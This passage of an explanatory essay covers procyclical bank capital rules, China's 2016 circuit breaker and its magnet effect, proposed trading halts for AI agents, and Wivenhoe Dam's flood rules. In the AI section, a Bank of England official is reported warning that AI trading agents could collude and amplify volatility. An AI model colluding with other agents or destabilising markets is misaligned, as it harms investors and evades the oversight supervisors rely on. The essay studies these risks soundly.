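| Loss of 1, fixed weight | 7 | 100% | 87.5 |
| Higher weight, no loss | 8 | 125% | 80 |
| Higher weight and loss of 1 | 7 | 125% | 70 |

Even a fixed risk weight is procyclical, because a loss of 1 cuts the lending a bank's capital can support from 100 to 87.5. A model-based weight cuts it further, to 70. Goodhart, Hofmann and Segoviano argued in *Bank Regulation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations* that procyclicality is inherent in capital requirements and that Basel II could make it considerably worse.

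The bank could avoid this by selling new shares, but investors are wary of banks in a recession. Existing shareholders also tend to prefer shrinking the bank, because much of the benefit of new equity goes to creditors, whose claims become safer.

### When every bank shrinks at once

Cutting loans to 80 makes sense for one bank. Its borrowers can go to a competitor, and other investors will buy the loans it wants to sell. Expecting the same result when every bank does this would be a fallacy of composition, the error of assuming that what works for one member of a group works for all of them.

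In the example, each loan of 1 that the bank sells reduces the equity it needs by 0.10, which is 8 per cent of 125 per cent. If the bank sells at full value, it has to sell 20 to reach the minimum. At 95 cents on the dollar, it loses 0.05 of equity on each sale, half of what the sale frees, so it has to sell 40. At 90 cents, it loses as much equity as it frees and can't reach the minimum by selling. A bank that sells alone may get close to full value, but when all banks are selling similar loans, the usual buyers are selling too, and the price can fall so far that selling no longer helps.

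Banks can also shrink by refusing to renew loans, which harms borrowers more directly. A company that can't refinance may lay off staff or default, and its suppliers and customers then become riskier borrowers. If this raises the average weight again, to 130 per cent, a bank with equity of 8 can hold loans of only about 77. Each bank has little reason to consider this effect, because most of the harm falls on other banks and their customers.

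Something similar can happen when banks trade shares, bonds and currencies. Banks usually measure the risk of this trading by value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. If a portfolio's one-day value-at-risk is $1 million at the 99 per cent level, the bank expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. The loss on that day could be $1.1 million or $100 million, and the value-at-risk would be the same. Banks often estimate value-at-risk from the past year's prices, so a quiet year produces a low figure and a burst of volatility raises it. A bank near its limit then has to sell, which adds to the volatility.

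In *An Academic Response to Basel II*, Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001) objected to the rules while the Basel Committee was still drafting them. They argued that a bank acting on a forecast of volatility helps determine how volatile the market will be, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. This hardly matters in calm periods, because traders have different aims and their trades roughly cancel out. In a crisis, however, banks with similar models try to sell at the same time.

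Daníelsson and his co-authors also drew on simulations in which value-at-risk rules restricted the investors most willing to take risks, who would otherwise have bought when everybody else was selling. The rules made prices fall further after a shock and caused some markets to break down that would otherwise have kept working. The co-authors wanted better measures of risk, and supervisors with enough discretion to relax the requirements in a crisis, but they did not oppose regulation in general.

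The historical examples support only part of the argument that bank capital rules can deepen a downturn. In October 1998 the dollar fell from 131 to 112 yen in two days, as many banks and hedge funds that had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets all tried to reverse the trade. In the stock market crash of 1987, institutions using a hedging method called portfolio insurance tried to make the same trades, and the futures markets they depended on stopped working properly. Both episodes show that identical strategies can deepen a fall, but bank capital rules caused neither. In 2001 the evidence that regulation itself would have this effect therefore came mainly from simulations.

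### German loans after Lehman

Capital rules amplify a recession only if requirements rise in the downturn and banks respond by lending less, according to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2009). Researchers who simulated Basel II generally agreed that requirements would probably become more cyclical. It is harder to test whether higher requirements reduce lending, because in a recession companies want to borrow less and banks become more cautious whatever the rules are.

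Behn, Haselmann and Wachtel avoided this problem by studying Germany, where banks adopted the new system in stages. A bank with approved models moved its loans to them one business unit at a time, in an order it had agreed with the supervisor years before. When the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the 41 banks using models had moved an average of 62 per cent of their loans. The same company could therefore have a loan with a model-based weight from one of these banks and a loan with a fixed weight from another. The company's prospects and demand for credit were the same for both loans, so a difference in how the loans changed was more likely to come from the capital rule.

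The study used 182,966 loans to 107,025 companies from the German central bank's register of loans of €1.5 million or more. Of those companies, 7,159 had both a loan with a model-based weight and one with a fixed weight, from different banks that used models. After Lehman's collapse, banks' average estimate of the probability of default rose from 4.1 to 7.8 per cent. The average weight rose by 6.7 percentage points from 43.7 per cent, which added about €0.54 to the capital needed for a €100 loan. The final version of the study, *Pro-Cyclical Capital Regulation and Lending* (2016), reports that banks cut loans with model-based weights by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points more than loans with fixed weights.

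Companies mostly failed to replace the lost credit. In the 2013 version, total borrowing fell by 5 to 10 per cent more at companies with only model-based loans than at companies with only fixed-weight loans. This effect is larger than the effect on a typical loan because banks cut their biggest loans the most. The study provides only weak evidence that companies with more model-based loans also paid more interest.

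The banks using models were larger than the others, but the crisis does not seem to have hit them harder for other reasons. If it had, they should also have made deeper cuts to their fixed-weight loans, and Behn and colleagues found no such difference after allowing for characteristics such as the banks' size and equity. Banks also do not seem to have moved to the new system first with loans they were going to cut anyway. They had an incentive to start with their safest loans, where the saving in capital was greatest, and they tended to start in industries where they were most active. In the crisis, banks cut risky loans more than safe ones and did not cut more in the industries they knew best, so any bias from the order of adoption would have made the effect look smaller.

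Among the banks using models, those that started with below-median equity cut their model-based loans by 2.9 per cent more than the rest. This is consistent with the capital requirement causing the cuts, since these banks had the least room to absorb a higher requirement.

The effect was still much smaller than the simple example suggests. A bank with no spare capital would have had to cut lending by about 13 per cent to offset a rise in the average risk weight from 43.7 to 50.4 per cent. The measured difference in lending was less than a third of that, so banks probably met much of the higher requirement from capital they already held above the minimum.

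The study compares model-based weights with fixed ones, so it can't show what would have happened without capital requirements. Even after the increase, an average model-based loan of €100 required only about €4 of capital, half of what a fixed-weight loan required. Basel II was therefore more lenient for these banks throughout, and it did damage by becoming stricter during the downturn. Behn and colleagues also leave open whether the cuts made the banks safer, which would count in the rule's favour.

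### Evidence that the effect was small

The European Commission looked for the same procyclical effect of capital requirements across the whole economy, and reported in 2010 and again in 2012 that the evidence for it was limited. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2016) reached a similar conclusion in work with the ECB and the European Systemic Risk Board. It found that requirements had been fairly stable since 2008 and that banks' estimates of default and loss did not follow the business cycle closely. The EBA recommended that the EU keep its risk-sensitive rules.

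The full report, the EBA's *Cyclicality of Capital Requirements* (2016), repeatedly describes this stability as surprising, since many European countries had been through deep recessions. It also cautions that the data covered barely one full cycle and came mostly from large banks, whose identities the analysts did not know. The figures were totals for whole portfolios, so they could not show which borrowers had lost credit.

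The EBA raises the possibility that banks kept their requirements stable by changing whom they lent to. The German data show something like this. For the model-based loans, the ratio of risk-weighted assets to loans rose sharply until the second quarter of 2009, then fell for about a year and levelled off. Behn and colleagues calculated that the ratio would have continued to rise if the banks had kept lending the same amounts to the same companies. A nearly stable average may therefore hide a large withdrawal of credit from riskier companies.

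However, the German result measures how much more banks cut one kind of loan than another, so it does not show that the effect on the whole economy was large. In a survey used in the EBA's report, banks indicated that capital rules had restricted their lending, but less than poor growth prospects had. The two findings are compatible if the rules made credit noticeably scarcer for companies that depended on certain banks but had only a modest effect on total output.

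Voluntary buffers are another reason to expect a modest effect. A bank that entered the recession in the worked example with equity of 11 could absorb both the loss and the higher weight without reducing its loans below 100. As with the surplus reserves of 1936–37, the buffer helps only if managers are willing to use the extra 3 rather than cut lending to preserve it. German banks with little equity reacted more strongly, which suggests that buffers did soften the effect.

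### The countercyclical buffer

Basel III, the rules the Basel Committee agreed after the financial crisis, kept risk weights and added a safeguard against their side effects. National authorities can raise a countercyclical capital buffer when total credit is growing excessively and lower it in a downturn (Basel Committee 2022). The standard indicator compares the ratio of credit to national income with its long-run trend. The buffer normally ranges from zero to 2.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets. Authorities usually give banks up to a year's notice of an increase but let a cut take effect at once.

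In the worked example, a buffer of 2.5 per cent would require the bank to enter the recession with equity of 10.5 instead of 8. After a loss of 1, it has 9.5. If the authority releases the buffer as the weight rises to 125 per cent, the bank can keep loans of 95, compared with 70 without a buffer. If the authority does not release it, the bank must still meet a requirement of 10.5 per cent and can keep only about 72. The extra equity would still protect depositors, but it would barely increase the amount the bank could lend.

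The buffer therefore has the timing problem that Friedman described for monetary policy. Behn and colleagues doubted that it would have helped in Germany in 2008, because the shock came from abroad and German credit growth might not have given warning of it. But they also cite a study of Spain, where rules varied the provisions that banks had to make against future losses. It found that lower requirements in bad times helped banks to keep lending.

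The first large test of the countercyclical buffer came in March 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic closed much of the world economy. The Bank of England cut its buffer from 1 per cent to zero, and several other authorities also released theirs. Many countries had little or nothing to release, including the United States, which had never raised its buffer above zero. The Basel Committee (2022) found that temporary cuts in capital requirements had supported lending during the pandemic. It found weaker evidence for releases of the countercyclical buffer, and thought this might be because authorities had used it so little. Governments were also guaranteeing business loans at the time, so the effect of any single measure is hard to isolate.

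Basel III also has a capital conservation buffer, which stays in place at all times. A bank may use the buffer to cover losses, but then faces limits on dividends until it rebuilds it. Managers who expect shareholders to punish them for a missed dividend have good reason to cut lending before drawing on the buffer. Investors may also demand more capital in a recession, even if the regulator allows less.

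A second requirement can prevent a willing bank from using some or all of its buffer. The leverage ratio requires capital of at least 3 per cent of total assets, without risk weights, and the same capital counts towards both requirements. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 with an average risk weight of 30 per cent. The 8 per cent rule requires capital of 2.4, and buffers of 5 per cent add 1.5, for a total of 3.9. The bank can use only 0.9 of that 1.5 before its capital falls to the leverage minimum of 3. In *How usable are capital buffers*, Leitner, Dvorak and colleagues found that this overlap partly constrained euro-area banks between 2016 and 2022, and they expect it to continue, especially at the largest international banks.

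Using only a leverage ratio would remove the procyclical effect of changing risk weights, but it would bring back the problem Basel II was meant to solve, since a risky loan would need no more capital than a safe one.

Some authorities have tried to make the buffer less dependent on forecasts by keeping it above zero in normal times, so that they can release it if an unexpected shock hits. The Basel Committee's *Newsletter on positive cycle-neutral countercyclical capital buffer rates* (2022) supported this approach, which remains voluntary. A later Committee statement, republished by Mondo Visione, reported that a growing number of countries had adopted it. The drawback is that banks need more capital in ordinary years.

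Regulators were still implementing the last parts of Basel III in 2026, although the Basel Committee had completed the rules in 2017. In March the Fed and two other American agencies withdrew a disputed 2023 proposal and issued three new ones (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). The new version set no date for banks to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026). In the euro area, the ECB kept banks' capital requirements broadly stable for 2027 (ECB, 2026).

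Every year the Fed runs a stress test, which estimates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession, and uses the results to set part of their capital requirements. In September the Federal Reserve (2026) also finalised changes intended to make those requirements less volatile.

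## Trading halts in China in 2016 and their proposed use for AI traders

Banks with similar risk models can sell the same assets at the same time, and so can shareholders who fear that others will sell first. Many countries try to interrupt such selling with a market-wide circuit breaker, a rule that stops all share trading once an index falls by a set percentage from the previous day's close. China introduced one in January 2016 and dropped it after four trading days, because the market had hit the rule's limits twice and many investors blamed the rule. Officials at the Bank of England are now considering similar halts for markets in which AI systems trade.

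### Why exchanges stop trading

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6 per cent, and parts of the market stopped working. A presidential commission concluded that planned halts were better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure", and American exchanges adopted the first circuit breakers in 1988. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by American exchanges and trading firms, quotes this argument and traces how the rule has changed since.

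A trading halt gives investors time to find out whether the news justifies a fall in prices, and gives buyers time to arrive. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares a rush to sell to a bank run, since it can send prices spiralling downwards. Circuit breakers are the standard tool against such runs, but the paper describes them as poorly understood.

### Four trading days in January

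China introduced its circuit breaker in response to a crash between June and August 2015, when the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, lost 45 per cent of its value. The China Securities Regulatory Commission asked for comments on the rule in September and announced the final version on 4 December. From 1 January 2016, a 5 per cent move in the index, up or down, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move would close the market for the rest of the day.

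The first trading day under the rule was Monday 4 January. According to *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, the index had fallen 5 per cent by 1:12 p.m., and trading stopped for 15 minutes. Less than seven minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached 7 per cent, and the market closed at 1:33 p.m., almost an hour and a half early.

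On Thursday, the index had fallen 5 per cent by 9:42 a.m., twelve minutes after the opening, and trading halted. It resumed at about 9:57, and the market closed for the day at 9:58, after roughly 13 minutes of trading in total. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day. By then the market had lost more than a tenth of its value in four days.

Jian and colleagues suspect the rule because the market had been fairly calm from October to December and, in their view, there was no major economic news in those four days. But Chinese shares fell further later in January, after the rule had ended, so investors must have had other reasons to sell. It is harder to determine how much the rule added to the fall.

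### The magnet effect

The main suspected cause is the magnet effect, in which the prospect of a halt pushes prices towards the level that triggers it. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994. A fund that needs to sell 1,000 shares by the end of the day would normally sell a few at a time, because a large order pushes the price down. But if the index has fallen 4.5 per cent and trading stops at 5 per cent, the fund may lose its chance to sell, so it sells everything at once and accepts a worse price. When many funds do this, their orders push the index's fall to 5 per cent and trigger the halt.

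The second Chinese threshold made this problem worse. When trading resumed after the first halt, the index was at about 95 per cent of the previous day's close, and a further drop of only 2.1 per cent would stop trading until the next day. Investors had 15 minutes during the halt to think about this, and anyone who needed to sell that day had good reason to do so in the first minute after it ended.

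Something similar had already happened in the United States on 27 October 1997, when the Dow set off the American circuit breaker for the first time, at 2:36 p.m. Trading resumed at 3:06, the index kept falling, and at 3:30 it reached the second threshold, which closed the market for the day. The consensus afterwards was that the low thresholds, the threat of closure and the small gap between the two thresholds may all have added to the selling.

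The American thresholds had also tightened without anyone deciding to tighten them, because the exchanges had set them in points rather than percentages. As prices rose, each threshold shrank as a share of the index. The first threshold was 250 points in 1988, or 12 per cent. By October 1997 it was 350 points, or only 4.5 per cent, a fall that the Dow had matched on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges soon switched to percentages and set the first threshold at 10 per cent.

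| Rule | First threshold | Second threshold | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 1997 | 4.5%, 30 minutes | 7.1%, rest of the day at that hour | 2.6 points |
| China, January 2016 | 5%, 15 minutes | 7%, rest of the day | 2 points |
| United States, March 2020 | 7%, 15 minutes | 13%, 15 minutes | 6 points |

China chose thresholds close to those American regulators had judged a mistake almost twenty years earlier, in a market that had recently been much more volatile.

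### A model of selling before the halt

Subrahmanyam assumed that some investors need to sell. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, show that a halt can push prices down even when investors are free to keep their shares. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) explain the mechanism in an early draft.

The model has two groups of investors who disagree about how fast a company's dividends will grow. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy extra shares. While the market is open, the optimists can adjust their holdings after every piece of news, so they never owe more than they can repay. The share price is an average of what the two groups think the share is worth, weighted by each group's wealth.

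Investors cannot adjust their holdings while the market is closed. Bad news during that time could ruin an optimist with debts, so optimists sell shares before the close until they owe nothing. The only possible buyers are pessimists, who will pay no more than they think the shares are worth. The price at the close therefore depends entirely on the pessimists' view, however little of the market they own.

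For example, suppose optimists value a share at 100 and pessimists value it at 90. If optimists hold nine-tenths of the wealth, the price in an open market is about 99, and a closure lowers it to 90. If the groups are equally wealthy, the price falls only from 95 to 90. The harm is greater when pessimists hold less of the wealth, which surprised Chen and colleagues.

Optimists anticipate the closure, so they start to sell to reduce their debts as the price nears the threshold. Their selling lowers the price and makes it more volatile, both of which make the closure more likely. The increase in risk is negligible far from the threshold and grows as the price approaches it. A regulator who chooses a threshold by counting how often the index fell that far in the past will expect too few halts, because the past prices come from a market without a circuit breaker.

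Halts also have some benefits in the model. They make very large daily price swings less common, partly because prices can't move when nobody is trading, and this may spare some investors from having to sell during the day to cover losses. But the model leaves out panic and poor information, the problems that circuit breakers are supposed to solve, so it is better suited to estimating their harms than their overall value. In its basic version, a halt also lasts until the end of trading, which resembles China's 7 per cent rule more than a 15-minute pause. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that in most theoretical models halts are harmful compared with uninterrupted trading, though in some, price limits can help.

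### Evidence from Chinese and American prices

Chen and his co-authors tested the model on futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, from 2013 to 2020. They found that volatility and trading volume rose as the index neared a threshold, and that sharp falls became more likely, as Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. These findings match the model's predictions, but a market that has already fallen 6 per cent is likely to be volatile even without a circuit breaker.

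Jian and colleagues had a better comparison because they looked at Chinese trading with and without the rule. They searched minute by minute for jumps, sudden moves too large for ordinary volatility to explain. In the last ten trading days of December, futures on the CSI 300 jumped in 13 of 2,700 minutes, or 0.48 per cent. Under the circuit breaker they jumped in 10 of 624 minutes, or 1.60 per cent, and the average jump was more than twice as large.

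Jumps also became more likely as the index approached the threshold. Jian and colleagues found no such pattern when the index moved enough to have caused a halt in a period without the rule. Near the threshold, traders wanted to trade more urgently, but the number of orders waiting to meet that demand hardly changed. Neither volatility nor the chance of a further small fall increased, so the ordinary measures showed no magnet effect.

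Ten jumps in four days is a small sample, and Jian and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe how those days would have gone without the rule. They also left out all trading after each day's first halt. Their results therefore support a magnet effect at 5 per cent but can't show whether the nearby 7 per cent threshold made it stronger. The evidence that it did is mainly the timing of the two closures and the American experience in 1997.

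Wang, Kim and colleagues also conclude, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, that the halts failed to stabilise the market. The halts may have interacted with price limits, which cap how far a single share can move in a day. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of Chinese shares that hit their daily ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of those ceilings on prices grew sixfold when the index came within 3 per cent of a market-wide halt.

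### The American halts of March 2020

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the S&P 500 fell 7 per cent on four days within two weeks, and trading stopped each time. The index never reached the second threshold.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
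| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The Chinese thresholds would have closed the American market for the day all four times. If prices had otherwise moved the same way on 18 March, investors could not have traded while the index recovered almost half of its loss. The falls that closed the Chinese market would have caused only a 15-minute pause under the American thresholds.

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the March halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and price swings soon subsided. The group saw no magnet effect at 7 or 13 per cent, partly because the index settled at levels largely unrelated to either threshold. On 11 March, for example, the index's largest fall was 6.07 per cent. The WFE, the exchanges' global industry body, found that traders held back from aggressive selling just before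 the halts, the opposite of the magnet effect.

Both groups represent firms that run or use the system. March 2020 was also a poor test of the magnet effect. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, and only the midday halt on 18 March resembled the situation the theory describes. The halt on 16 March came one second after the opening, before most of the shares had begun to trade, so no one had time to see it coming.

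Hui Chen, who helped develop the model, told Vereckey that he saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. Chen and the MWCB Working Group disagree about whether the halts were useful, but neither suggests that they did much damage. The design of the American rule most likely explains the difference from the Chinese episode. It left a wide gap after the first halt, so investors who stayed in the market had little reason to fear an early closure.

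### Why supervisors worry about similar AI traders

Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, says in her speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for low-risk work such as research. She thinks this could change quickly. If many AI agents react in the same way to the same trigger, they could make a volatile market worse.

Breeden said the Bank and its partners could use simulations to explore whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches, to "limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She did not propose a particular halt. She said the Bank and its partners could also explore whether markets are resilient enough to cope with AI agents, and whether the agents' goals could take account of public policy.

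The Bank has grown more concerned over the past year. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By April 2026 the Bank was planning tests for herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In November Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The committee gave a similar warning about volatility in its assessment that month (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

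Jón Daníelsson and Andreas Uthemann have extended Daníelsson's 2001 warning about banks' risk models to AI. Hansen and Lee (2025) summarise part of their argument in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. Widespread use of AI may lead firms to model markets in similar ways and so trade more alike. AI also reacts quickly to shocks, which would intensify a crisis once it began. Daníelsson and Uthemann add that a supervisor who relies on the same AI engine as the firms may not see the weakness they share until it is too late. The supervisor could then approve each firm's position for the same mistaken reason that the firm took it.

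Supervisors have started to ask about this dependence, though mostly because of cyberattacks. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026) reports that American regulators are asking banks which advanced models they use and whether they can control autonomous systems.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, tried to estimate how much AI traders could amplify market losses. In their model, AI traders share some errors, their trades move prices, and developers retrain the systems on those prices. This feedback multiplies a loss by 1/(1 − r), where r rises with the share of investors using AI, the similarity of their signals and the strength of the feedback. Meng and Chen put r between 0.15 and 0.35, so a severe loss of 10 would become about 11.8 to 15.4.

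That range depends on uncertain inputs. Meng and Chen infer from a trend towards similar portfolios between 2013 and 2024 that about 70 per cent of institutions use AI, but portfolios can become similar for other reasons, such as the growth of index investing. They also acknowledge that they cannot directly establish how strongly AI predictions feed back into prices.

### Experiments with language-model traders

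Hansen and Lee, economists in the Federal Reserve system, found that language models copied other traders less than people did. They repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 financial professionals. Each trader receives a private clue about an asset's value and can see how earlier traders acted. A trader who ignores the clue and follows the trend is herding.

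The four language models followed their private clues in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, while the professionals did so in 46 to 51 per cent. The models ignored their clues because of other people's trades in at most 9 per cent of decisions, compared with about 20 per cent for the professionals. When the models ignored their clues for this reason, they tended to trade against the trend.

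However, the models were not simply more rational. They gave too little weight to what other traders might know, and when Hansen and Lee told them how to maximise profit, they herded in some cases where herding was profitable. They also did badly when red stood for good news and green for bad, which suggests they had learned human habits from their training data.

These results give some reassurance about bubbles that grow because investors copy one another. They provide little evidence about Breeden's concern, because AI traders that never copy each other can still sell together if they read the same news and interpret it the same way. In the experiment, each trader had different private clues, and Hansen and Lee deliberately left the effects of shared models to later research. They also cite *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025), which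 found in an experiment that language models' answers varied less than people's. Less variation could steady a market or leave fewer buyers when the models sell.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of shared information by simulating a market for one asset whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Language models traded alongside "noise traders", who placed random orders. With accurate information, the price stayed closer to the true value when language models made up a larger share of traders, because the models bought the asset when it was cheap and sold it when it was expensive.

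Ross and colleagues then gave every model the same misleading commentary, describing the displayed value as 25 to 30 per cent too high. The benefit reversed, and in a market of only language models, the average gap between price and true value rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent when the commentary was neutral.

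The test was deliberately severe, since the models saw unanimous commentary in every round, including instructions to trade on the lower value. The test shows that shared misinformation can turn stabilising traders into destabilising ones, but not how often real markets would produce such conditions. In a separate test, more capable models' trading errors were more alike, so better models may not solve the problem.

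### What a halt for AI traders would need

None of these experiments included a trading halt, so nobody yet knows whether AI traders would rush to sell before one. There is some reason to expect they would, since selling before a closure can be profitable and the models in Hansen and Lee's study became more willing to follow the crowd when instructed to maximise profit. If several firms' agents run on similar models, they may also decide to sell at nearly the same price. Chinese investors took a minute or two to push the market to the second threshold on 7 January, and automated traders could do so faster.

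The Chinese case therefore supports setting the first threshold well outside the market's normal range, leaving a wide gap before the next one, and pausing trading briefly instead of closing the market until the next day. Chen told Vereckey that a volatile market such as China's needs wider thresholds than the American one. If AI trading makes prices more volatile, thresholds that suit today's market could become too tight, much as the American ones did when the Dow rose.

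Chen also prefers halts that respond to signs of disorderly trading instead of price alone. For AI traders, a regulator might look for agents that repeatedly trade against reliable information. Traders would find such a halt harder to anticipate than one triggered by a fixed percentage change in price, but the regulator would have to tell a faulty model from a correct one within minutes. In the simulation by Ross and colleagues, selling was a mistake only because the commentary was false, and the same orders would have moved the price in the right direction if it had been true.

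A halt could apply to AI traders alone, but it would remove their buy orders as well as their sell orders. Human investors who expected this might sell before the halt, which would recreate the magnet effect among traders the halt didn't cover. Halting everyone avoids that problem but prevents people from buying when AI traders have pushed prices too low.

Speed is another difficulty. In March 2020 the futures exchange CME learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. Traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in those intervals. Such a delay would matter much more if AI agents did most of the trading. Automatic pauses can be far quicker. In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9 per cent in a quarter of an hour, and an automatic rule at CME paused a key futures contract for five seconds. Prices rebounded within minutes, though the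 timing alone doesn't prove that the pause was the cause.

A pause also helps only if something changes before trading resumes. People can use 15 minutes to check a rumour or find a buyer, but an AI agent that rereads the same misleading commentary may place the same order again. After March 2020, CME arranged for futures to reopen five minutes before shares to give share traders fresh prices. Firms using AI agents might need a similar source of new information, or a person to review the agents' orders before they resume trading.

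Central banks can try some of these designs in simulation before using them in a real market. In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank will observe language models as they manage portfolios in an artificial market. They plan to look for the causes of correlated behaviour and test possible interventions. To detect a magnet effect, the agents would have to know about the halt in advance and have time to respond to it.

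## Flood-control dams and levees

A flood-control dam stores part of a river's flow during heavy rain and releases it later, when the river downstream has room for it. Like China's circuit breaker, many such dams follow rules that change abruptly at a set threshold, in this case the water level behind the dam. In January 2011 the engineers at Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of the Australian city of Brisbane, kept releases low for several days, partly to keep rural bridges open. They then had to open the gates wide while other rivers were also pouring into the city. Lawyers and engineers argued for eleven years about how much of the damage was caused by the way the dam was operated.

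### A small reservoir

Suppose a river carries 2, 4, 8, 8, 4 and 2 units of water in the six periods of a flood, and the town below floods when the flow exceeds 4. A dam above the town has empty space for 10 units. One operator might keep the gates shut until the reservoir is full, while another might release up to 4 units per period from the start.

| Period | Inflow | Gates shut until full: release | Space used | Up to 4 from the start: release | Space used |
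|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

Under the first operator, the flow at the town peaks at 8, the same as with no dam, while under the second it never exceeds 4. The first operator fills 6 units of space with water that the river could have carried safely, and has only 4 units left when the large inflows come.

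Still, nobody at the dam knows in period 2 that the inflow is about to double. If the rain stops then, keeping the gates shut has done no harm, while the second operator may have needlessly flooded a low bridge or wasted drinking water.

In this example, even the worse operator leaves the town no worse off than it would be without a dam. But a dam can raise the peak above that of the natural flood if its releases meet a tributary at the wrong time. Suppose a tributary joins below the dam and adds 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 7 units. Without the dam, the town's peak would be 9. If the operator releases 4 units in every period from the second onwards, the last release meets the tributary's 7 and the peak is 11. Shutting the gates in the last period would fill the reservoir exactly to capacity and hold the peak to 7, but the operator would have to know that the tributary was about to rise.

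Operators can also make a flood larger than it would naturally be by lowering a full reservoir quickly. If 8 units are flowing in and they fear the dam will fail, they might release 11. If the first operator's dam collapsed in period 4, the flood would be even larger, because the 10 units stored behind it would join the 8 already in the river.

### The rules at Wivenhoe

Wivenhoe Dam's two purposes, water supply and flood control, compete for the same space. Ford and Gardner (2021), in *NSW Supreme Court overturns initial Brisbane Flood class action decision*, explain that water up to 67.0 metres above sea level is the region's drinking supply, about 1,165 billilon litres. The space from there to 75.7 metres is for floods and holds about as much again. After a severe drought between 2001 and 2008, the region had good reason to want the lower part full.

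Wivenhoe Dam controls only about half of the Brisbane River's catchment. Two large tributaries, Lockyer Creek and the Bremer River, join below it, and no dam operator controls their flow. Water takes about 26 hours to travel from the dam to central Brisbane. Engineers therefore must choose a release a day before it reaches the city, without knowing how much water the tributaries will be carrying by then.

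Seqwater, the state-owned company that runs the dam, gave its engineers a manual with five aims in order of priority: keep the dam safe, protect urban areas, limit disruption to rural life, finish with a full drinking supply and protect wildlife. The manual contained four strategies for meeting these aims, and the engineers were to choose among them based mainly on how high they predicted the water would rise.

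| Strategy | Predicted level | Main aim | Limit on flow (cubic metres per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 67.25 to 68.5 m | Keep rural bridges open | About 1,900 |
| W2 | 68.5 to 74 m | Move from protecting bridges to protecting the city | 3,500 at Lowood and 4,000 at Moggill, or the natural peaks there if lower |
| W3 | 68.5 to 74 m | Protect the city | 4,000 at Moggill |
| W4 | Above 74 m | Protect the dam | None |

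Lowood and Moggill are measuring points below the tributaries. According to the manual, homes were expected to start flooding when the flow at Moggill reached 4,000 cubic metres per second. The manual also barred the engineers from opening the gates for flood control until the water level had passed 67.25 metres.

Under W4, the engineers could release as much water as they needed to stop the level rising, even if this flooded the city, because the city also needed the dam to survive. Wivenhoe has three "fuse plugs", sections of embankment designed to wash away if the water gets too high. The first washes away at 75.7 metres, and after that nobody can control how much water comes out.

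### From 2 to 12 January 2011

On 2 January, after a wet December, the water stood at 67.10 metres and at most 10 millimetres of rain was forecast over the next four days. The duty engineer declared the flood over and shut the gates, which also let volunteers rescue lungfish from the pool below the spillway. A day later, the forecast had risen to as much as 150 millimetres over three days. The level was still below 67.25 metres, so under the rule the gates stayed shut.

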